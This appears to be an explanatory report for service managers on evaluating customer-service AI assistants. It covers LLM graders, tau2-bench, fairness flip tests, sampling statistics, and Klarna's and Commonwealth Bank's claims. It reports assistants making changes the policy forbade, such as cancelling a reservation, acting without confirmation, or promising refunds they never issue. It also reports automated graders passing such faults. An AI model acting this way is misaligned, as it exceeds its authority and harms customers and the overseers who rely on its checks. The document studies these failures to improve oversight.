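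Debt management had the largest gain in satisfaction but remained furthest behind human agents. Its assistant works out possible instalment plans for people with overdue personal loans and helps them choose one. It has to calculate correctly and speak tactfully to people who may be in serious difficulty. Gupta and colleagues call it the hardest of the five areas but don't show which part of the job customers found lacking. A manager might take the 23.6-point gap as a reason to offer these customers a human agent early.

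### Whether the grades predicted the live results

If test grades predict customer satisfaction, a company can reject bad versions of an assistant before customers use them. Nubank compared grades with satisfaction for successive versions of its card-delivery assistant. The two versions whose grades improved most, with failure rates 20 to 25 points below the original's, also had the largest gain in satisfaction, at 37 points. A version whose grades barely improved had almost no gain in satisfaction.

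Gupta and colleagues call this a strong correlation but do not give a coefficient. Access to tracking data and the power to send a new card could have improved both the grades and customers' opinions, even if the grades are not a good guide to smaller changes in wording. Nubank also used the grades to reject some versions before the live tests, so nobody knows whether customers would have liked any of them.

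The pattern does not hold across types of request. In debt management, the failure rate fell by only 3.5 points while satisfaction rose by 40. In the credit-limit assistant, failures to use the customer's account details fell by 15 points and failures of empathy by 11, but satisfaction rose by just 4.5. Each assistant had its own criteria, so a manager can't use the card-delivery results to estimate how much better grades would raise satisfaction elsewhere.

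Alcobaça and colleagues also tested whether grades from simulated conversations match grades from real ones. For four versions of the card-delivery assistant, the correlation was 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect match. With only four versions, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about a quarter of the time. The simulated grades ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two. The simulated customers also wrote much more than real ones, typically 111 words per conversation compared with 19. An assistant that handles their full explanations well may struggle with a customer who writes only "card???".

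In real conversations, the best of the four versions still failed 29.7% of the grader's checks on average. The checks include whether replies were concise, and the grader itself makes mistakes, so this figure is not the share of customers who received wrong answers.

In addition to grading conversations, Nubank tries each promising version on about 1% of its traffic and watches satisfaction, self-service, escalations and errors before expanding it. A manager with far fewer customers would have to run such a trial for longer, since 1% of a small service may produce only a handful of survey answers a week. During the trial, someone should compare a sample of transcripts with the written procedure, because a fault that none of the criteria covers won't lower the grades.

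## Can the automated grader be trusted? Three studies from 2026

If the grader misses a fault, the grades won't show it, even when the criteria cover that fault. Nubank compared its grader with its analysts, but a company that buys a grader from a supplier may never have done this. Studies from 2026 suggest that a grader can be reliable on one quality and nearly useless on another.

### Voice calls: close on efficiency, far apart on safety

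In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026) had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 grade 242 conversations with voice assistants, 122 about telecom problems and 120 about retail orders. All three work at Sprinklr, which sells customer-service software. Many telecom customers couldn't send picture messages or had lost their service, and most retail customers wanted to return, exchange, change or cancel an order. Three trained reviewers scored the same conversations using the same written definitions, typically spending 24 to 36 minutes on each. Purwar and Choudhary (2026) wrote those definitions for an earlier benchmark, presented in *MM-tau-p²*.

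The table gives average scores. The human scores are those of the first reviewer, which the paper uses as its standard. A higher score is better in the first five rows and worse in the last two.

| Quality | Telecom: human | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | Retail: human | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn efficiency (ideal number of turns ÷ actual number) | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
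| Asked for the confirmations it needed | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Got critical details right, such as order numbers | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Took irreversible actions only after confirmation | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Reached the goal after mishearing the customer | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Customer had to repeat or correct something | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
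| Turns needed to recover from an error | 1.67 | 0.42 | 0.93 | 2.51 | 1.88 | 2.02 |

The graders' scores were close to the reviewer's on turn efficiency and needed confirmations in both industries, and on critical details in retail. Their scores for recovery from mishearing were far too high. In telecom, the reviewer found that the assistant reached the goal in about 5% of such cases, while the graders' figures were 27% and 32%. A manager who relied on the graders would have underestimated how often a misheard phone number or email address kept the assistant from reaching the goal.

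The largest gap was on irreversible actions, such as cancellations and charges. The score is the share of these actions that the assistant took only after the customer had explicitly confirmed them. By this definition, the telecom reviewer found nearly every action safe, while the graders found about four in five unsafe. Singh and colleagues describe the human reviewers as stricter here, but their definition implies that the reviewers were more lenient. If the telecom reviewer was right, most of the warnings a manager got from these graders would have been false alarms. Singh and colleagues think escalation explains part of the gap. When a customer's SIM card is locked, for example, the assistant should hand the case to a human agent, but the graders sometimes penalized it for not finishing the job itself.

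The wording of a criterion may also have affected the scores. The researchers had the graders score "safety recall", which they define as the confirmations an assistant requested divided by the cases that required one. This is almost identical to their definition of needed confirmations, yet GPT-5 gave the telecom conversations an average of 0.995 on one and 0.204 on the other. The reviewer gave 1.00 and 0.86. A manager can check for this problem by giving the grader the same criterion in two wordings.

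The human reviews used as the standard also have weaknesses. In one group of telecom conversations, the three reviewers counted an average of 1.3, 4.9 and 2.0 turns to recover from an error. The measure of needed confirmations is a share, so it can't exceed 1, but some of the reviewers' averages did. They can't always have applied the definition as written.

The study also compares only averages. Suppose a reviewer fails 10 of 100 conversations and a grader fails a different 10. Their averages match, but the grader has missed every conversation the reviewer failed. For the same reason, Singh and colleagues' proposed correction factors would be of limited use. Multiplying the graders' telecom safety score by five would correct the average, but it wouldn't show the manager which calls were unsafe.

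Singh and colleagues report that in retail, the graders' average scores for ten qualities rose and fell with the reviewer's, with a correlation of 0.91 for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 for GPT-5. Much of this correlation comes from one quality, the count of recovery turns, which has much higher values than the others. Without it, the correlations fall to about 0.70 and 0.76.

### How a grader can be consistent and wrong

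To find out whether a grader picks the right conversations, researchers need conversations with known outcomes. A simulated customer-service test called tau2-bench provides them. A language model plays a customer who contacts an airline or a shop. The assistant has a written policy and can look up and change records in a database. Each task has an answer key that lists the actions the assistant should take and what the database should contain at the end. In many tasks, the assistant should refuse the request and change nothing.

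Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran 90 of these tasks with two models as the assistant, four settings for safeguards and three repeats, which makes 2,160 conversations (90 × 2 × 4 × 3). He then scored them in several ways:

| Scoring method | What it checks | Answer key needed |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own scoring | Whether the final database and the required actions match the answer key | All of it |
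| Grader | The transcript, including the assistant's actions | None |
| Grader with policy | The same, plus the company's policy | None |
| Change check | Whether the assistant changed the database, and whether it should have | One yes or no per task |

In one conversation, a customer asks the airline to cancel a reservation. The policy doesn't allow it, but the assistant cancels anyway and the conversation ends politely. The grader passes the conversation, but the benchmark's scoring fails it because the database is wrong. The change check, a simple rule that uses no language model, labels the cancellation as a change that should not have happened.

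The grader, GPT-4.1-mini, judged every conversation twice and gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. It agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2%. Im's counts show how both figures can be true:

| | Grader passed | Grader failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark passed | 1,136 | 17 | 1,153 |
| Benchmark failed | 929 | 78 | 1,007 |
| Total | 2,065 | 95 | 2,160 |

The two methods agreed on 1,214 of 2,160 conversations (56.2%), with 1,136 passes and 78 failures. The grader was consistent because it passed 95.6% of conversations. A grader that passed every conversation without reading it would agree with itself 100% of the time and with the benchmark 53.4% of the time. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (see the section on Nubank), is only about 0.07 here. A supplier who advertises a grader's consistency has therefore shown very little about its accuracy.

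The benchmark's scoring can also be wrong, so Im and a colleague reviewed 120 of the conversations without seeing the scores and judged whether the assistant had handled each request correctly. Im weighted the results to represent all 2,160 conversations. The benchmark matched the human verdict 81.8% of the time, the change check 76.6% and the grader 58.4%. Calling every conversation correct would have matched it 56.8% of the time. The benchmark can also miss a broken rule that leaves no trace in the final database. Im cites another study of the airline tasks, in which 8 to 17% of the assistant's changes broke the policy even though the final database was right.

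The reviewers found 11 conversations in which the assistant had made a change that the policy forbade. The grader passed all 11, with or without the policy. In these tests it saw shortened versions of long transcripts, so Im repeated them with full transcripts and stronger models:

| Scoring method | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
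| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |
| Change check | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's own scoring | 0 | 9 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was much better at catching forbidden changes, but once it had the policy it also gave failing grades to 40 of the 55 conversations in which the reviewers had found nothing wrong. The policy made it stricter without helping it tell good conversations from bad ones. Eleven cases are too few for precise rates, and all the graders came from OpenAI. Another company's model or a better prompt might do well. A manager should still compare the grader's verdicts with human ones again after any change to its model or instructions.

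The question "Did the assistant follow the policy?" also worked poorly for people. Im and his colleague first agreed on 65% of the answers, and on 74% after meeting to clarify the criterion. None of the four scoring methods in the main test did better than answering "yes" every time. Im suggests splitting a policy into clauses that someone can check one by one, like the numbered steps of the lost-card procedure.

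The change check did well for such a simple rule, but it misses refunds of the wrong amount or to the wrong account. It caught only 24 of the 53 conversations in which the reviewers disagreed with the assistant's decision about a change. It also requires someone to specify beforehand whether a change is right. Im proposes that companies do this for each type of request, which could work for an address update. It won't work for refunds in general, because whether a refund is due depends on the purchase date, the product and its condition. The company does know the right outcome for test cases it writes itself.

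### Changing one detail in a transcript

Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, tested graders without needing to know the right verdict. They took real contact-centre transcripts, changed a detail that shouldn't matter, and checked whether the verdict changed. The graders scored human agents, whose pay and promotion can depend on the result. The researchers work at Observe.AI, which sells software for contact centres.

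The researchers tested 18 models as graders on 3,000 transcripts from 12 industries. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent had greeted the customer. The researchers varied 13 kinds of detail in the transcripts. Some concerned the agent's identity, such as a name that suggests a gender, ethnicity or religion. Others added background, such as the agent's earlier scores, a job title or a note that the customer was a VIP. The rest changed the agent's style, for example from "I apologize for the inconvenience" to "Sorry about that". Another model checked that each new version kept the original meaning, and people then checked that model's work.

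The main measure is the flip rate:

pairs of transcripts with different verdicts ÷ all pairs compared.

The flip rate ranged from 5.4% to 13.0% across the models, so with the worst model about one verdict in eight depended on something irrelevant. Information about an agent's past performance had the strongest effect, with flip rates of up to 16.4%. A grader that is shown an agent's poor past scores may be more likely to mark that agent down again. Telling the models to be fair helped only modestly, and the more accurate models weren't necessarily fairer.

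Some of these flips are probably random, since a model can give different verdicts on the same transcript. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues therefore also graded unchanged transcripts several times, to compare the flip rates for changed and unchanged transcripts. A few flips may be correct. If the question is whether the agent acknowledged the customer's concern, "I am so incredibly sorry to hear that" arguably deserves a different answer from "I see". The researchers still count any change of verdict as a fault.

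The study doesn't show how graders treat an AI assistant, but past scores could plausibly bias them in the same way. A company comparing two versions of its assistant should remove version numbers and earlier failure rates from whatever the grader reads. Otherwise the grader may favour the version described there as improved.

### Tests to run on the assistant itself

A manager can test the assistant with the same method, and can also change details that should matter. Suppose the policy allows refunds within 30 days of purchase. A customer who bought a scarf 29 days ago should get a refund, and one who bought it 31 days ago should not. Changing only the customer's name should not change the decision.

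| Detail changed | First version | Second version | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of the purchase | 29 days | 31 days | Refund, then refusal |
| Product | Scarf | Earrings, which the policy excludes | Refund, then refusal |
| Customer's name | Emma Clarke | Imran Malik | Same decision |
| Tone | Polite | Angry | Same decision |
| Persistence | Accepts the first refusal | Objects three times | Refusal both times |
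| Customer's claim, when the order record shows 31 days | "I bought it 29 days ago" | "I bought it 31 days ago" | Refusal both times |

Both halves of a pair are needed to show whether the assistant applies the limit. An assistant that refuses everyone will still handle the 31-day purchase correctly, and one that pays everyone will still handle the 29-day purchase correctly. The last row shows whether the assistant checks the order record or just believes the customer.

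The manager can write these cases without technical help, but should decide the correct results before running them. This often exposes gaps in the policy. For example, it may be unclear whether day 30 counts, or whether the period starts on the day of purchase or delivery. If experienced staff disagree, the company needs to clarify the rule before it blames the assistant.

An engineer then sets up test customers and orders so no real money moves. The name has to change everywhere, including in the order record, or the assistant may refuse because the names don't match. The date also needs care, because a purchase that is 29 days old on Monday is 31 days old on Wednesday. tau2-bench solves this with a simulated clock that always shows the same date. A company can do the same, or recalculate the purchase date for each run.

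The manager should check the payment system as well as the reply, since an assistant may promise a refund without issuing one. The wording can vary as long as the decision is the same, so an angry customer might reasonably get a longer apology. These tests don't need a grader because the expected decision is yes or no.

Passing the test cases shows that the assistant handles those cases. It may still fail when a customer describes a purchase in an unusual way or asks about two orders at once. Real complaints are a good source of new cases because they contain combinations nobody at the company would have invented.

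### Why each test needs many runs

Because a model's answers vary, a single run is weak evidence. Suppose the assistant gets the 31-day purchase right 90% of the time. A manager who tries it once will probably see the right answer and move on. The chance of eight right answers in a row is 43% (eight 0.9s multiplied together), so a manager who tries it eight times has a 57% chance of seeing at least one error.

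The same figures apply to customers. If an assistant applies a simple refund rule correctly 90% of the time, and eight customers each ask about a purchase made 31 days ago, at least one will probably get the wrong answer. Who gets a refund therefore depends partly on chance.

The number of runs limits what a perfect result can prove. If all the answers in *n* runs are right, the highest error rate that remains plausible is about

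1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

Eight right answers in a row are compatible with an error rate as high as 31%. At that rate, all eight would be right only 5% of the time. By the same 5% standard, thirty right answers in a row are compatible with an error rate as high as 9.5%, and 150 with 2%. A manager might use thirty runs for most cases and 150 where a mistake would be expensive.

Repeats are just as important when the detail shouldn't matter. If the assistant is right 90% of the time whatever the customer's name, a single run for each of two names will give different decisions by chance 18% of the time (0.9 × 0.1, counted twice). The manager should compare rates over repeated runs. If the assistant is right in 27 of 30 runs for Emma Clarke and 26 of 30 for Imran Malik, there is no sign of bias. If the figures are 27 and 18, the p-value is about 0.015, and an engineer should investigate. With twenty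 pairs of names, a gap or two might appear by chance, so the manager should repeat any suspicious result before acting on it.

These calculations assume that the runs are independent. If an outdated help page was online on Tuesday morning, thirty runs that morning may all fail for that reason. Spreading the runs over several days gives a better estimate and may also reveal a change the provider has made to the model.

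### What rare faults do to flags

Tests cover only the situations the company has thought of. To find other faults, the manager still needs a grader to read real conversations and flag the suspicious ones. Even a fairly good grader will produce mostly false flags if faults are rare.

Suppose an assistant handles 100,000 conversations a month and 2% of them are faulty. The grader catches 80% of the faulty conversations and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones.

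| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Sound | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,500 | 93,500 | 100,000 |

Only 1,600 of the 6,500 flags, about one in four, are correct. The grader wrongly flags only a small share of the sound conversations, but there are so many of them that the false flags outnumber the correct ones. The section on the time oversight takes gives the hours needed to read all 6,500.

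The manager therefore shouldn't report a fault rate of 6.5%. A better estimate corrects for the grader's mistakes:

fault rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate).

Here that gives (6.5% − 5%) ÷ (80% − 5%), or 2%. But the estimate's accuracy depends on the rates used. If the manager believed the grader wrongly flagged 4% of sound conversations instead of 5%, the same 6,500 flags would give an estimated fault rate of 3.3%.

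The grader in this example is better than those in Im's study. We can use the human verdicts from that study to roughly estimate how often each grader caught a badly handled request and how often it wrongly failed a well-handled one. The table applies these estimates to the same 100,000 conversations.

| Grader | Faults caught | Sound conversations flagged | Total flags | Real flags | Faults missed |
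|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 80% | 5% | 6,500 | 1,600 | 400 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 8% | 3% | 3,300 | 150 | 1,850 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70% | 23% | 24,200 | 1,400 | 600 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 100% | 74% | 74,500 | 2,000 | 0 |

These rates come from 120 simulated conversations on tasks that were often designed to lead the assistant into a mistake. A company's own figures could be far better, particularly with narrow criteria like Nubank's. But a manager who sees only a short list of flags can't tell whether the assistant made few mistakes or the grader missed them. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, would give the manager the fewest flags to read but miss more than nine in ten faults.

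Reducing false flags usually helps more than catching a few extra faults. If the grader in the example caught 95% of the faults, 28% of its flags would be real. If it still caught 80% but wrongly flagged only 1% of sound conversations, 62% would be real, and the total number of flags would fall from 6,500 to 2,580. The manager can also point the grader at conversations where faults are more common. Among 1,000 disputed refusals, of which 200 are wrong, the original grader would raise 200 flags, 160 of them real.

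The missed faults are harder to study because the 400 are spread among 93,500 unflagged conversations. A random sample of 500 of those would contain about two. Planting known faults is more efficient. An engineer can take 100 sound transcripts in which the assistant paid a refund for a 29-day-old purchase, change the age to 31 days throughout, and mix them with ordinary conversations. Each refund now breaks the policy, so the grader should flag it. If it catches 80 of the 100, its true catch rate for that kind of fault is probably between 71% and 87%. Testing for a different fault, such as failing to ask about recent payments, requires a separate set of transcripts.

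### Whether the grader's written reason helps

Graders usually give a short reason with each verdict, and a manager with thousands of flags will be tempted to read the reason and skip the transcript. Im's grader had to give one, but neither he nor the other researchers tested whether such reasons help people spot a wrong verdict. In Kim and colleagues' quiz, a fluent explanation made people more likely to accept a wrong answer. Similarly, when three flags in four are false, a persuasive reason could lead a manager to change an assistant that had done nothing wrong.

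A specific reason can still be very useful. One safeguard in Im's experiment was a second model that had to approve each change before the assistant made it. In one retail conversation, this checker rejected a legitimate change to an order five times. From the second rejection on, its stated reason was that the conversation had not confirmed the order's status as "pending". Anyone with the full record could have seen that this was false, because the order system had returned the status. The software gave the checker only the first 800 characters of each message, and the status began at character 950. In another conversation, the stated objection was that the customer had not proved their identity. The customer had, but the shortened version that the checker received left out those early messages.

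Both verdicts were wrong, but the reasons given for them helped locate the cause because each included a fact that someone could look up. If the checker had written only that the change seemed premature, a manager would have had to read the whole conversation and might still not have suspected the software. The cases also show why a manager should ask the supplier which material a grader receives and how much of it the software cuts off.

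A company can require this kind of reason, just as it can require sources in a for-and-against note. Each reason should include the criterion, the line of the transcript that breaks it, and the record that proves the fault. An omission leaves no line to quote, so the reason should instead give the missing step and where in the conversation it belonged. A reason such as "Step 3 missing: the assistant ordered the card in message 9 without asking about recent payments" takes a minute to check. The company can have the software send vaguer reasons back to the grader.

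Even good reasons help only if someone reads them. In the example, the grader passed the 400 missed faults, so a manager who reviews only flags will never see its reasons for those passes. Reading the reasons for a few dozen passes on high-risk actions, such as refunds and cancellations, can show whether the grader looked at the right evidence. If the reason for passing a refund mentions the assistant's courtesy but not the refund limit, the conversation is worth rechecking.

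The company can also test how the grader's reasons affect its reviewers. It needs a set of flags that experienced colleagues have already sorted into real and false. Half the reviewers see each flag with the grader's reason, and half see only the transcript and the name of the criterion. If the reasons save time but lead reviewers to uphold more false flags, the company can hide them until the reviewer has decided, as it can with the assistant's explanations.

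## Klarna: what the headline figures left out

Flags and graded transcripts rarely leave the service department. Senior managers and investors usually see a few totals, such as how many conversations the assistant handled and how much money it saved. Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later or in instalments, has published many totals like these since 2024.

### The record from 2024 to 2026

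In February 2024 Klarna announced the first month's results for an assistant built on OpenAI's models. The assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers finished in under two minutes, compared with 11 before, and repeat inquiries fell by 25%. Customers were about as satisfied as with human agents, and Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year. OpenAI repeats the main figures on its website, but it supplied the models, so this is not independent confirmation.

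The figure of 700 agents is an estimate of work avoided, and it is hard to reproduce. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million conversations come to about 420,000 hours, or a month's work for about 2,600 people. The number would fall to 700 if each agent handled almost four chats at once or if the 11 minutes included a lot of waiting, both of which are possible.

It is also unclear what Klarna counted as a handled conversation. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, quotes Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tried the assistant in 2024. He found that it recited the help pages accurately and then quickly passed him to a human agent. If Klarna counted chats like his, some of the 2.3 million conversations only added a step before the customer reached a human agent.

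In May 2025 the chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost when organizing its service and that the result was "lower quality". He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person. Many reporters took this to mean that Klarna had given up on AI, and IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire* still lists it among the companies that changed direction.

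Klarna kept the assistant running. The new hiring began as a pilot with two freelance agents, and a spokesperson told Ivanova that the company was "very much still AI-first". According to CX Dive (2025), the assistant was still handling two-thirds of inquiries, and Siemiatkowski hoped the flexible staff would eventually replace thousands of outsourced workers, who had been answering Klarna's customers all along.

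That November, CX Dive (2025) reported his claim that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. Observer's *Klarna’s First Public Earnings Report* (2025) reports that he did not think hiring was the right approach at the time. Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030* reports that he expects the workforce to shrink from about 3,000 to under 2,000, largely because of AI. The change in 2025 was that Klarna promised customers the option of reaching a human.

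Some of the later figures may not be new. In May 2025 the spokesperson said response times were 82% faster and repeat issues were down 25%. The earlier fall from 11 minutes to two is also 82%, and both the 25% and the two-thirds figure match those from the first month. The assistant may have performed identically for over a year, or Klarna may have been repeating its launch figures. A manager who receives a number like this should ask which months it covers.

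### Savings that don't appear in the accounts

Klarna's accounts include a line for customer service and operations, which covers more than the assistant's work:

| Period | Cost | A year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $240 million | $287 million |
| 2024 | $203 million | $240 million |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $50 million | $42 million |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $58 million | $51 million |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $54 million | $53 million |

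The annual figures come from the prospectus that Klarna published before selling shares to the public. Fintech Takes (2025), a newsletter, points out that costs fell by $47 million in the year before the assistant launched and by only $37 million in the year it launched. CX Dive (2025) reports that the service cost per transaction fell from $0.32 to $0.19 over two years, but those two years began in early 2023, about a year before the launch.

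Cuts in Klarna's own workforce don't isolate the assistant's effect either. Banking Dive (2025) reports 5,527 employees at the end of 2022, 4,352 a year later and 3,422 at the end of 2024, a fall of 21% each year. Klarna (2026) credits AI for much of its higher productivity. But outsourced agents aren't on Klarna's payroll, so these counts probably miss most of the people whose work the assistant took over.

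The $60 million saving and the higher costs of late 2025 can both be real, because a saving of this kind is a comparison with an estimate:

saving = estimated cost without the assistant − actual cost.

Klarna's customer-service costs rose by 19% over a year in which its active users rose by 32%, so the cost per user fell. But nobody can observe what Klarna would have spent without the assistant, so any figure for the saving depends on an estimate of that spending, and a higher estimate produces a larger saving.

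Klarna's 2026 releases report revenue up 27% in the second quarter and 12% in the third, but neither gives a figure for the assistant's work or savings. Customer service cost per active user rose year over year from 46 to 48 cents in the second quarter and fell from 46 to 44 cents in the third. The third-quarter release puts the third-quarter 2025 cost at $53 million, while CX Dive reported $50 million at the time. Future claims about the assistant will need careful reading, because The Paypers' *Klarna launches AI assistant for shopping* describes a new product, also called the Klarna AI-assistant, that makes purchases and bookings.

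### What the usual measures hide

In the same month that Siemiatkowski spoke of lower quality, Klarna reported that customer satisfaction had held steady. Both could be true, because average satisfaction could stay level while service got worse for the few customers with the hardest problems. Kate Leggett of the research firm Forrester told CX Dive that most of the questions Klarna received were simple and repetitive, and that customers with complicated ones complained of generic answers.

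Other service measures can mislead in similar ways:

| Measure | What it shows | How it can improve while service gets worse | What to check as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-service rate | How many requests closed without a human agent | Customers give up | Whether the refund or card arrived |
| Resolution time | How quickly conversations end | Customers leave early, or more of the questions are easy | Times for each reason for contact, including the wait after escalation |
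| Repeat contacts | How many customers had to come back | Customers phone instead, or leave the company | Calls, emails and disputed payments from the same people |
| Satisfaction survey | How those who answered felt at that moment | Unhappy customers don't answer, or the problem appears later | The response rate, and a second survey a week later |
| Escalations | How often a human agent took over | The company makes its staff harder to reach | How many customers asked for a person and never got one |

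Repeat contacts are the hardest of these to improve by accident, but the figure depends on how the company defines a repeat contact. A company that counts only customers who return within seven days will miss someone who waits ten days for a refund and then writes again. A percentage change is also hard to interpret without the starting rate. Klarna's 25% drop could be from 20% of customers to 15%, or from 4% to 3%.

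### A self-service rate that rises because customers give up

Suppose a shop's AI assistant receives 10,000 requests a month. The shop then hides the "talk to a person" button behind several extra questions and changes nothing else. The assistant solves as many problems as before, but 1,500 customers who would have reached a human agent close the chat instead.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant solved the problem | 5,000 | 5,000 |
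| Customer gave up | 500 | 2,000 |
| Human agent took over | 4,500 | 3,000 |
| Self-service rate | 55% | 70% |
| Average length of a conversation | 7.0 minutes | 5.5 minutes |
| Satisfied customers in the survey | 79% | 77% |

The self-service rate rises by 15 points because the software counts an abandoned chat as closed without a human agent. The average length falls because people who give up leave after two minutes, while a conversation with a human agent takes twelve. (Those the assistant helps take three.)

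The survey goes only to customers who never reached a human agent, and its results have barely changed even though the number of people who gave up has quadrupled. One in five customers who got help answer the survey, and 80% of those who reply are satisfied. Only one in fifty of those who gave up answer, and 10% of those who reply are satisfied. People who gave up account for just 40 of the 1,040 replies.

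The shop also saves money because its staff handle 1,500 fewer twelve-minute conversations, a total of 300 hours. The shop could announce that the assistant now does the work of two more agents.

To find the problem, the manager can take a random sample of 200 conversations that closed without a human agent and check in the order system whether each customer got what they needed. The sample would contain about 18 failures before the change and 57 after it. The manager could then report a stricter figure alongside the self-service rate, the share of all requests that the assistant demonstrably solved, which would have stayed at 50%.

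### Commonwealth Bank's missing calls

A company that relies on call volumes can misjudge how many staff it needs. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice assistant to answer calls. The bank said the assistant had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union objected that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank reversed the cuts, apologized and admitted that the jobs had not been redundant.

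The bank and the union could both have been right about the calls. Suppose customers make 50,000 calls a week and the assistant handles 2,000 of them, leaving 48,000 for the staff. If calls then rise to 53,000 and the assistant still handles 2,000, the staff get 51,000, more than the 50,000 they took before the bank introduced it. The 2,000 calls, like Klarna's $60 million, are a saving compared with what would otherwise have happened.

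Even a real fall in the number of calls may not reduce the work. If the assistant takes the easy calls, the remaining calls last longer on average. Answering 48,000 calls of seven minutes takes 12% more time than answering 50,000 calls of six minutes. Before cutting jobs, a manager should look at the total time staff spend on calls, how long customers wait and how much overtime the department pays.

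### From a total to its causes

A total can even improve while every part of the service gets worse. In this example, an assistant receives 10,000 requests a month, and the manager has split them by the reason for contact:

| Reason for contact | Solved in March | Solved in April |
|---|---|---|
| "Where is my order?" | 4,500 of 5,000 (90%) | 6,020 of 7,000 (86%) |
| Disputed refund | 1,500 of 5,000 (30%) | 600 of 3,000 (20%) |
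| Total | 6,000 of 10,000 (60%) | 6,620 of 10,000 (66%) |

The assistant did worse on both kinds of request, but the total rose because more of April's requests were easy. The manager should ask why the assistant solved fewer disputes and why there were 2,000 fewer of them, since some customers may have stopped trying.

The reasons usually come from a menu the customer clicks or a code a human agent enters, and they are broad. "Disputed refund" might cover late payments, wrong amounts and parcels that never reached the warehouse. Reading all 3,000 disputes would take too long, so software can first sort them into groups of similar conversations.

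It starts by reducing each conversation to what the customer wanted, often in a one-sentence summary written by a language model. Another model then turns that sentence into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. If each list had only two numbers, "Where is my refund?" might become (0.9, 0.1), "My money hasn't come back" (0.8, 0.2) and "The amount is wrong" (0.1, 0.9). The first two are 0.14 apart, and the first and third are 1.13 apart.

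A common method called k-means then forms the groups. An analyst chooses how many groups to make, say twenty, and the software picks twenty starting points. It assigns each conversation to the nearest point, moves each point to the average of the conversations assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. In doing so it tries to make this total as small as possible:

sum over all conversations of (distance to the centre of its group)².

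Finally, a language model reads a few conversations from each group and gives it a name, such as "refund for part of an order".

The manager can now rank the groups by how many customers in each didn't get a solution. A group of 1,000 conversations with 10% unsolved has 100 such customers, while a group of 400 with 60% unsolved has 240 and should come first. A group of five with four unsolved has the highest rate of the three, but that could easily be chance.

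The next step is to read about thirty randomly chosen failures from the worst group and their decision records. Suppose that in 22 of them the customer had returned only part of an order, and the assistant's instructions covered only whole orders. This problem then probably accounts for between 54% and 88% of the group's failures, an estimate precise enough to justify rewriting the instruction. The manager can then check whether the group's unsolved share falls.

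### How the groups can mislead

The software groups conversations by what customers wrote, so one group can contain problems with different causes. Ten people who ask "Where is my refund?" may be asking because of an outdated policy, a broken lookup or a slow bank. A single fault can also cause complaints in several groups. A lookup that returns old orders, as Keeta's did, can lead to complaints about refunds, deliveries and addresses. If several groups get worse in the same week, an engineer should compare their decision records for a shared fault.

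Conversations with customers who give up early are hard to group because they may contain only "hello" and "agent please", which leaves little meaning to compare. K-means must assign every conversation to a group, so these often end up in a vague one with a name like "general inquiry". A manager might reasonably skip a group with that name and miss the people who gave up in the example above. To avoid this, the manager can put very short conversations in a separate group before the software runs.

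The groups also depend on the analyst's choices. With ten groups instead of twenty, partial returns might end up inside a larger group about refunds, and different starting points can produce different groups from the same conversations. A pattern that appears in several runs is more likely to be real. The group names are unreliable because the model that writes them sees only a few examples, often the most typical. The manager should read some of the less typical conversations in the group, and a random sample from the whole service in case the software spread a problem across too many groups for it to be noticed.

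### More controls, more rollbacks

A department that starts reading samples like this will probably report more faults at first, even if the assistant hasn't changed. A 2026 survey by Sinch, which sells messaging and calling services to businesses, may show the same effect across companies. ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* reports that 74% of the more than 2,500 industry leaders polled had rolled back or shut down an AI agent that communicated with customers. The figure was 81% among companies that described their controls as fully mature.

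Sinch attributes the higher figure to better monitoring, which lets companies see failures sooner and act on them. If so, the figure is a good sign, since an overseer who never stops an assistant may not be looking for failures. But the controls may also not prevent failures. Companies with mature controls may run more assistants on riskier tasks, or may have built their controls after an earlier failure. The survey covered companies' controls and rollbacks but didn't measure how often their assistants went wrong, so its results can't separate these explanations.

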